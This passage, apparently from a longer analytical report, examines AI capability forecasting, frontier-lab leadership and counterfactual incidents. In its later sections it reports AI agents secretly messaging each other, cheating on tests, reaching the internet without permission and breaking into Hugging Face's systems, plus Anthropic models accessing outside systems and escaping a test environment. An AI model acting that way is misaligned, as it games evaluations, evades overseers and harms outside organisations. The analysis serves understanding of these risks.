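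Forecasters have done worst at predicting which abilities a model will have at a given loss. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, but someone who knew in 2023 that loss would reach 0.76 in 2026 could not have worked out that this would happen. Yudkowsky wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. One reason may be that smooth averages can hide sudden changes in what a model can do, as the random appearance of abilities in small models suggests.

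So aggregate measures have been easier to forecast than particular abilities over about a year, provided the growth rate didn't change. Over several years, forecasters have often been wrong about both, usually by expecting too little progress. A forecaster can allow for changes in the growth rate without knowing what will cause them. The ECI's growth rate has clearly changed once since early 2022, and perhaps a second time. If changes come at random about that often, the chance of at least one in the next three years is between 47% and 72%. For the next year, it is between 19% and 35%, and even if the rate doubled halfway through that year, the forecast would be wrong by only about six months of progress at the old rate.

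## Which company leads and how far it matters

People often cite the identity of the leading company as something in AI that nobody can foresee. It makes the future unpredictable only if chance determines which company leads and the outcome depends on which one does. If everyone could see that OpenAI would lead, the outcome could be predictable even if it depended on OpenAI's character. A forecaster also wouldn't need to know which company would lead if all the likely leaders would behave alike.

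Knowing which company will lead matters more when the risk differs more between companies. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 4% if company A leads and 6% if company B leads, and each is equally likely to lead. A forecaster who doesn't know which will lead would estimate 5%, and learning the leader would change that estimate by only one percentage point. If the two risks were 1% and 30%, the estimate would be 15.5%, and learning the leader would change it by 14.5 points.

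### Who has led since 2023

Epoch AI's data from September 2026, along with its later updates, give a dated record of which developer had the highest score on the ECI:

| Date | New leader | Model | Margin over the previous best, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | (start of the record) |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 |
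| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6.6 |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.4 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | About 2 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 |

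About a week after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes them as the top two models on the index.

The lead passed between companies eleven times in 33 months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leading model after GPT-4, with each model typically leading for about seven weeks. This count makes the contest look more random than it was, because in Epoch's September data eight of those changes were one OpenAI model replacing another.

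OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between GPT-4's release and early December 2026, or about 73% if GPT-4's first year is excluded. Google led for only 39 days. Such a lopsided result would be surprising if chance alone had picked the leader from the three companies. OpenAI had lasting advantages, so always guessing "OpenAI" would have been fairly accurate.

Some changes in the lead are also too small to trust. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in Epoch AI's September data, but trailed it by 0.3 in another version of the data. ProPakistani, a news site, reported the June result as Anthropic's return to first place, by 161 to 160. The uncertainty range around each score is about six points wide, so it is unclear which model was better.

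Which company leads also depends on the type of work. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but only 164 on its software index, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although they thought it was bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

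The leader's country, and the small group of companies it comes from, have been much easier to predict than the company itself. Only three companies have led since GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind. Computing power probably explains much of this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

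### The size of the lead

We can use the same data to compare the best models of the top two developers at regular dates. We can convert the gap between them from points to months by dividing it by the frontier's growth rate, which Epoch puts at 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and 14 points a year afterwards.

| Date | First | Second | Gap in points | Gap in months |
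|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 5.1 | 10 |
| Middle of 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI | Google | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Middle of 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Middle of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Between these dates the gap was sometimes wider. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the model was 5.8 points, or five months, ahead of Anthropic's best listed model. The list leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already built, so OpenAI's real lead was probably smaller.

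A forecaster who predicted every six months that the current leader would still be ahead half a year later would have been right two times out of five by the middle of 2026. A prediction that the gap would be under seven months would have been right every time. The comparison favors the second prediction, because a range is easier to hit than a name and we chose the seven-month limit after seeing the data. The gap varied a lot, but its rough upper limit seems predictable.

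The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have also stayed within months of the best closed models. Epoch AI found that they have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

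At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months, not four. One possible reason for the difference is how people count the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, which passed a certain score 4.3 months before the open-weight DeepSeek R1 did. That number is the lag on the day R1 caught up, and it leaves out the following months, when closed models pulled ahead again. The post also says that the first model to pass a score has often had some luck on the test. Researchers usually test more closed models, so this luck may exaggerate the closed models' lead.

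### What the leading developers do differently

The companies differ most clearly in who controls them. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. According to a Fortune article that month (*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*), public shareholders will have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their company.

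Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote or their control of most decisions. This makes Anthropic's conduct depend more on what a few people believe and less on what shareholders want. Because seven people share the founders' vote, the death or departure of one would matter less than in a company with a single founder in charge. The founders' control ends only if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

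Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has had the right to appoint OpenAI's directors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where two founders hold about half of the votes. Ordinary shareholders can't force a change of course at any of the three companies, and the people who can differ from one company to another. Formal powers don't settle who wins in a crisis, though. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days.

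The companies' release decisions differ less than their ownership. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic sold Fable 5.2 to all paying users but kept Mythos, a version with fewer restrictions, for vetted groups. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards in its public version. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous model. Both companies sold models with dangerous abilities and relied on restrictions to control how the public used them.

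Whether the leading company publishes its model weights matters more than whether it is OpenAI or Anthropic. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or make them keep its safeguards. When the leader keeps its weights private, the rest of the world gets comparable abilities roughly four to seven months later, which gives software companies some time to prepare.

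### What competition and law make alike

In its early years, Anthropic gave some people the impression that its launches wouldn't meaningfully advance the frontier, although it never made a firm public commitment. It has since taken the top score four times. This is the best evidence that competition can override a company's original intentions, though Anthropic may have changed its mind about what was safe.

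Customers reward much the same things from every developer. OODA Loop reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as two Anthropic models and one Meta model on Artificial Analysis's test of coding agents. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, many people keep paying for the most intelligent model, but a task becomes much cheaper once an open model can do it. If a closed developer stopped improving its models, its customers could soon get the same capabilities from open models for much less.

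The companies' safety policies are also similar. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic training make biological weapons. They then test for those abilities before deciding how to develop or release a model. Laws also encourage similar policies. The European Union's AI Act requires every developer of the most powerful general-purpose models sold there to assess and reduce serious risks, and California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

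In the autumn of 2026, the two leading companies also came closer to agreeing on how fast to develop AI. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for developers to slow down jointly. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models the same month, "at a real competitive cost" in its executives' words. When Jakub Pachocki then published OpenAI's losses, he acknowledged, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

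OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about who should check the limits. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's two essays mentions outside checks, while Kaplan's reply for Anthropic suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. This difference could matter a good deal if a company had a strong reason to cheat. For now, though, which of the two leads probably affects the outcome less than their different ownership suggests.

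### How a small lead could become decisive

That conclusion assumes that the leader is only slightly ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. For today's companies, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems come to do most of the research at the leading companies.
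2. The company with the best AI therefore does research fastest.
3. Its lead grows, which gives it even better AI for research.
4. Eventually rivals can no longer catch up with it or resist what it does.

We can see how far this could go by returning to the example in which AI does all the research and capability doubles in 12 months, then 9, then 6.75. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same course three months behind. If T is the number of months until the rival's progress would run off to infinity, the leader has only T − 3 months left, and its capability is

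(T ÷ (T − 3))^2.41

times the rival's. The exponent comes from the fact that each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. At the start T is 48, so the leader is only 17% ahead. In the case where each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last, the same three-month lead shrinks in importance:

| Months from the start | Leader's capability relative to the rival's, if progress accelerates | The same, if progress slows |
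|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 times | 1.21 times |
| 36 | 2 times | 1.12 times |
| 42 | 5.3 times | 1.11 times |
| 44 | 28 times | 1.10 times |

The leader is three months ahead in both columns, so its lead in capability can become enormous while its lead in time stays the same. The calculation doesn't show what a company could do with 28 times its rival's capability. A large advantage in writing software may not give it control over factories or armies, which take time to build.

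### Why the leader might not get away

The most common reply is that ideas spread. DeepSeek matched o1-preview in about four months, even though OpenAI hadn't published its method. Researchers change jobs, products show what is possible, and companies can study each other's models. This limits how long a lead lasts, but the table shows that a lead of a few months might be enough if progress accelerates sharply. Ideas would also spread more slowly if the leader kept its best models to itself.

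Research also needs computing power for experiments. A company with slightly better AI researchers but the same number of chips may gain little speed, because its experiments have to wait for those chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world adds about 2.5 times as much AI computing capacity each year as the year before, but no company can quickly get much more than the chips it has already ordered. The recent speed-up at Anthropic, which Davidson cites, suggests that this limit isn't absolute, however. Mowshowitz quotes someone at METR who thinks that more efficient use of computing power explains a large part of the recent acceleration. An AI that does more with the same chips would weaken the limit but not remove it.

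The strongest reply seems to be that rivals have nearly the same tools. A company three months behind has AI researchers as good as the leader's were three months earlier, and they speed up its work too, so the lead in the example stays at three months. For the lead to grow in months as well as in capability, the leader would have to improve faster at each level of capability than its rival does on reaching that level, for instance because it has more chips. If the leader sells its best model, rivals may even be able to use it.

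Companies just behind the leader also have a reason to try harder than the leader does, because a better product can win them the leader's customers, while a leader's new product partly replaces its own sales. The economist Josh Lerner found in 1997 that disk drive makers trailing the leader were the most likely to innovate. This pressure keeps close races close, but it may do little once the gap is wide, because companies that fall too far behind may give up.

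The feedback in the decisive-lead argument is a form of increasing returns, like the one in Arthur's market. AI companies could have this feedback even without automated research, since a leader earns more and can therefore buy more chips and train better models. So far the feedback has been too weak to lock in a leader. GPT-4's ten-month lead disappeared in 2024. OpenAI was 7.5 points ahead at the end of that year, but only 0.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by late February 2025. Large leads tend to shrink partly because we notice them at their peak, but strong increasing returns should have made these leads grow.

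Older technology markets suggest that even a locked-in lead can end. Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) describes how Netscape dominated early web browsing, then lost to Microsoft, which built its browser into Windows. Microsoft later lost ground too, and Google, which didn't exist during the first contest, now has the most popular browser. By the time Google launched it in 2008, smartphone apps were starting to take over much of the browser's role. But Microsoft stayed ahead for years, and a lead that long in AI research might prevent rivals from ever catching up.

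If automated research does produce a runaway lead, the company that benefits might be whichever is ahead when the acceleration begins. With OpenAI and Anthropic about level, that could depend on which finishes a training run first or which suffers a six-week delay. Chance would then largely determine which company leads, even though the outcome would matter enormously.

### What would show leads widening

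Past leads are a poor test of this danger, because AI did much less of the research in 2024 than it does now. These measures would give some warning, although the thresholds in the last column are only rough judgements:

| Measure | Recent value | Sign of widening |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two developers | Under two months at each half-year point since mid-2025, and about five at its widest in between | More than six months, and still growing half a year later |
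| Lag of the best open-weight models | About four months | More than eight months |
| Gap between a developer's best internal and best released model | About 7 points on Anthropic's own index, or six months | Growing faster at the leader than at its rivals |
| Research speed | About double its earlier rate at Anthropic, with no comparable estimate for OpenAI | Faster at the leader than at rivals for several releases in a row |

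If Anthropic had sped up from 14 to 28 points a year while OpenAI stayed at 14, Anthropic would gain 7 points on OpenAI every six months. The near-tie in November 2026 suggests that OpenAI has sped up too, but one pair of releases isn't enough to be sure. Anthropic may also have a larger lead among unreleased models.

Neither public rankings nor the two companies' pretraining losses, which aren't comparable, can be used to tell whether a lead is widening. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan wants developers to track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This speedup is the most relevant of the three to whether leads will widen. In a comment on Redwood Research's blog, a reader recalls that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark named better data on the speedup as one of his priorities for the year. To show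 that a lead is widening, several companies would have to measure the speedup in the same way and include their unreleased models.

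## Chance incidents and individual decisions in AI development

Single decisions and accidents may also change the course of AI development. We can't rerun these events, but we can make counterfactual claims about what would probably have happened if they had gone differently. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

### A method for judging counterfactuals

We can judge a counterfactual in four steps:

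1. Change as little of the real history as possible. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who edited a 1996 book on counterfactuals in world politics, called this the minimal-rewrite rule.
2. Ask whether someone else would soon have done the same thing.
3. If so, estimate the delay.
4. Ask whether the effect of that delay would have faded or grown.

The second step depends on the difference between a trigger and an underlying cause. A spark can trigger a forest fire, but the underlying cause is a forest dry enough to burn. Suppose sparks land in a dry forest about once a week, at random, and rain ends the dry spell after ten weeks on average. If a ranger stamps out one spark, the chance that another will land before the rain is

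1 ÷ (1 + 1/10) ≈ 91%.

If sparks land only once a year, the chance falls to 16%. So removing a trigger usually prevents the outcome only if triggers are rare compared with how long the underlying conditions last; otherwise, it mostly delays the outcome.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times a few months later that the company's leaders had ordered the release only in mid-November, because they feared that a rival would launch a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot and put it online 13 days after the order. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Google's managers declared a "code red", and Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

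The smallest change to this history would be for OpenAI's leaders to wait for GPT-4. OpenAI finished training that model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so it could have caused a similar stir about three and a half months later than ChatGPT did. Google also had a capable unreleased chatbot, Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022, and Character.AI had opened its chatbot to the public that September. If these three companies each had a 5% chance per month of releasing a chatbot that caught on, there would have been an even chance that at least one would do so within about four and a half months.

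That 5% is a guess, and the actual release dates can't confirm it. Anthropic held Claude back partly to avoid setting off a race, and released it only after ChatGPT had started one. OpenAI had also sold developers access to similar models for months without causing a public sensation, so the sensation depended on someone offering a good model free on a simple web page. A delay of a few months seems most likely, but a year or more is possible.

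Some people think ChatGPT's release started the AI race, while others think it only showed the public what was already happening. There is some evidence for both views. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing quickly for a decade, and GPT-4 already existed. But the surge in spending surprised even professional analysts. In May 2023, Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue about 50% higher than they had expected. If the release brought that surge forward by six months, it probably also brought later models forward by up to six months. Nothing suggests that this effect on timing would have kept growing.

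The effect on OpenAI may have been larger, because a company that released an equally good chatbot three months after a rival would probably have received much less attention. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so the release can't have caused the law, although it may have influenced the final text.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

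On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned as president the same day. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire both men and anyone who wanted to join them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a mostly new board.

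If Sutskever had voted the other way, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed. He might not have been dismissed later either, because the board hadn't agreed on replacements for three directors who had left earlier that year, and the new members might have sided with him.

One vote probably decided whether Altman was dismissed, but the dismissal had little effect on OpenAI's research because he returned within days. A lasting dismissal would have had a larger effect, but it is hard to find a small change that would have made it last. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and many expected to lose that money if Altman left. If the directors had refused to reinstate him, most of the staff would probably have moved to Microsoft, which already had rights to use OpenAI's models. They would have lost some months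 but continued much the same work for a different employer.

According to news reports at the time, OpenAI's board asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to take over OpenAI and merge the two companies, and he declined. If he had accepted and the staff had stayed, two of the three leading developers would have become one, and it is hard to see what would soon have undone the merger. So the ownership and control of these companies could have changed much more easily than the technology they were developing.

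People still disagree about why the board acted. Many outsiders saw a conflict between safety and speed. Toner later described a loss of trust, giving the example that the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In 2024, a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board also concluded that the reason was a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development. If so, the dismissal is weak evidence about how a board would act if it thought a model was dangerous.

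The most lasting effect may be on what directors expect. Unlike an autocrat who dies in office, a dismissed executive can come back if the staff and investors insist. Future directors at any AI company will know this, and it may make them less willing to use their formal powers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking skills, although nobody had told them to. This is an outline of the events, mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

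| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team begins repairs, which also wipe the messages |
| 8 July | Tests resume, and agents set up a new message board |
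| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a more independent account. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

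If one agent had not started the main message board with a request for help, the others would probably have found another way to communicate within hours. That request is the most obvious trigger, but another agent had set up a different board about five hours earlier, which attracted less use. Agents had also been leaving each other notes since May, and they started again almost as soon as OpenAI had finished its repairs.

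Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, but this didn't stop it, because any of the others could continue. If each of 700 agents independently had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all would refuse is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. Vasily Arkhipov's judgement could matter so much in 1962 because, if the popular account is right, one officer's objection was enough to stop a launch.

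The choice of target depended more on luck. The agents had quickly found a way to get the answers to their tasks by cheating. But they believed that OpenAI's automatic scoring system would check how they had got the answers, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check. If the agents had known this, most would probably have handed in their answers, and they might never have attacked Hugging Face.

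### Why some such incident was likely

The conditions behind the attack were much more persistent than any one agent's mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR found that agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating.

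OpenAI had left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. In a later experiment, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven of the 700 would have remained, with far fewer partners. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but this claim deserves some caution because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with the incident in mind.

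These explanations come mostly from OpenAI. METR looked mainly at one week and didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report. But an experiment by OpenAI's rival Anthropic supports the explanation about training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

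A human decision might still have prevented this particular attack. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the messages between agents that another team had seen in May. If someone had told them, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before 8 July. However, agents from other developers were already involved in similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in separate incidents, the earliest in April.

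Anthropic's incidents had a different trigger. A misconfigured test gave the models internet access after Anthropic had told them they had none, so they mostly assumed that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. One model recognised that its target was real and stopped. Despite the different triggers, both companies had tested models with reduced safeguards and too little live monitoring, on tasks that rewarded persistence. This suggests that someone would soon have had a serious incident of this kind even if OpenAI had prevented its own.

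### What followed from the break-in

Anthropic writes that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led it to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and that it found its three incidents within two days. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic hadn't yet reached the third. Without the break-in, these incidents might have stayed unknown for months or longer.

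It also slowed some research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Anthropic says the incidents led to more discussion about slowing down the most advanced AI.

Some of the political response can be linked just as clearly to specific incidents. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to hacks by rogue AI agents. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their models, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announces a subpoena over the break-in, and the Pennsylvania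 Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that 15 states jointly demanded answers.

California went furthest. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replies that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

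Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, adds that the state began investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. Courts usually ask whether a general kind of harm was foreseeable, and the evidence about underlying causes suggests that it was, even though nobody could have foreseen that the agents would attack Hugging Face because of a mistake about scoring. OpenAI's reply is compatible with this, because a danger can be common to a whole industry and still be one that each company should have guarded against.

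Other policies that look like consequences of the break-in may not be. Fortune (2026) reports that on 2 June, more than a month before the break-in, the White House ordered a framework for reviewing advanced models. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that said their models should not hack systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that this wording followed a series of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The order of events makes a connection plausible but doesn't prove one.

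### Removing several people at once

A more ambitious counterfactual is a speculative history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky never speaks to Altman, Nick Bostrom or DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, and no prominent scientist worries about advanced AI. As a result, nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

In this story, AlexNet still wins its contest, and Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies still develop language models. But they treat the models as dull office software and see no reason to make them much bigger. The world reaches the level of GPT-3.5 in 2025 and GPT-4 in 2026, about three years later than it actually did. By then chips are better and the companies are rich, so progress is very fast once they begin to scale up, and something like GPT-6 exists by early 2027. Few people have worked on safety, and it doesn't seem urgent until 2028, when companies already depend on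 systems they don't understand.

So the delay in capability shrinks from three years to less than one, while the lack of safety research does more and more harm. This possibility is interesting, but the story's author admits that it isn't evidence. The story also breaks the first rule of the method, because it removes several people and three companies and changes who can make the most advanced chipmaking machines. With so many changes, we can't tell how much any one person mattered.

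Critics of the story expect a world much closer to our own. One suggested that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them, AI would now be six months to a year behind, with different companies in the lead and less concern about catastrophe. The idea of thinking machines was already familiar from philosophy classes, science fiction and news about Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Inventors such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would match people. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and investors sped up AI development slightly, and others would have made similar connections a little later.

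The author replied that this takes technology for granted. Solar power was neglected for long periods even though it was possible, and companies whose founders worried about safety behave differently from those whose founders didn't. The solar example shows that delays of decades can happen, but a delay that long is less likely for language models because a company could make money from one much sooner than from an early solar panel. The point about founders is stronger, because even the critics expected less work on safety without these people. Both sides therefore expect concern about the technology's dangers to depend more on these people than the technology itself does.

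### Counting AI incidents

If the details of incidents depend on chance but their causes persist, the number of incidents might be climate-like. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, from fatal crashes of self-driving cars to faked videos. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses this database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. A forecaster who expected the same growth in 2025 would have predicted 364 incidents, close to the 362 that the Index counted.

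Part of that accuracy is luck, and the count isn't a reliable measure of danger. The Index first reported 123 incidents for 2023, but its later growth figure implies about 149, because people added cases after the year ended. The database relies largely on news reports, so it grows when journalists become more interested in AI. One faked video also counts about as much as an attack by 700 agents.

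The number of incidents also depends on how much people use AI. If people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55% rise in incidents would mean that incidents per use had fallen by almost half. To measure how dangerous the systems are, we need to know how many times people used them, and the database doesn't record this.

Underreporting makes the count too low. The victims hadn't noticed Anthropic's incidents, so no journalist could have reported them. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically. The White House's framework wouldn't solve this because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it has no process for companies to publicly report harm that models cause before the models are released. If governments begin to require public reports, the count could jump even if the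 systems are getting safer.

Anthropic's review is a better kind of measurement because it covers a known number of tests. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one per 47,000. At that rate, a company would have a 19% chance of at least one incident in 10,000 similar runs and a 95% chance in as many runs as Anthropic carried out, so something that almost never happens in a single run can become likely across a whole company. With only three cases, the true rate could easily be a fifth of this or nearly three times as high, and the estimate applies only to similar models and tests.

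### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to expect this in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to stop it. Small failures happen all the time in any large system, and in a system with both features, some of them will eventually combine into a disaster.

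Perrow's main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They reduced the emergency water supply because they believed the reactor had too much water. Each problem was minor or understandable by itself.

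If Perrow is right, preventing one trigger does little good, because another combination of failures will occur. As long as the design stays the same, accidents should happen at a roughly steady rate for a given amount of use, whatever sets off each one. The Hugging Face incident resembles his description. Agents turned a shared service for installing software into a message board, a use OpenAI hadn't intended, and the break-in came about three days after the first message. OpenAI's staff discovered them a week after that.

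Critics think Perrow gave up on prevention too easily. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but no such warning reached Three Mile Island. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins and others have therefore blamed poor management more than complexity. OpenAI's misused software fits Perrow's view, but its failure to act on what one team saw in May fits the critics' view equally well.

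Air travel is the clearest evidence that the accident rate isn't fixed. Airliners are complex and leave crews little time to correct mistakes, yet the number of fatal accidents per flight has fallen roughly tenfold since 1970. Airlines and regulators achieved this partly by investigating accidents thoroughly and sharing what they learned. Perrow's argument works better as a forecast of what happens when people change nothing. However, a lower rate may not reduce the total number of incidents if use grows faster than the rate falls. If incidents per run fell tenfold while the number of runs grew a hundredfold, there would be ten times as many incidents.

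### Why the response is harder to predict

Anyone who knew in early 2026 how companies were testing their agents could reasonably have expected some of the agents to attack outside systems before long. Governments' responses would have been much harder to predict, because the same accident can lead to very different policies.

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, Germany immediately shut eight of its reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022, while France kept nearly all of its own. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, though its government had weakened that law only months before Fukushima. France depended on nuclear power for most of its electricity. Even the response to an accident therefore has underlying causes, and a forecaster who knew this background could have made a reasonable guess about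 what each country would do.

The response to the Hugging Face break-in also depended partly on existing trends and partly on who was president. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users, as Boone notes, so it isn't surprising that state attorneys general acted quickly. The federal government took a milder approach. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump, who had resisted new safety rules, said AI companies should police themselves. A different president might have used the same incident to demand a licensing law.

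Chance also affected which incident the public heard about first. If Anthropic had discovered its own incidents in April, the first widely known case would have involved a few misconfigured tests instead of hundreds of agents working together. The industry might then have quietly made repairs, which could have prevented the attack in July. Or the later attack might have looked like a familiar problem. We can't tell which, because the OpenAI incident was both the first to become public and the most serious.

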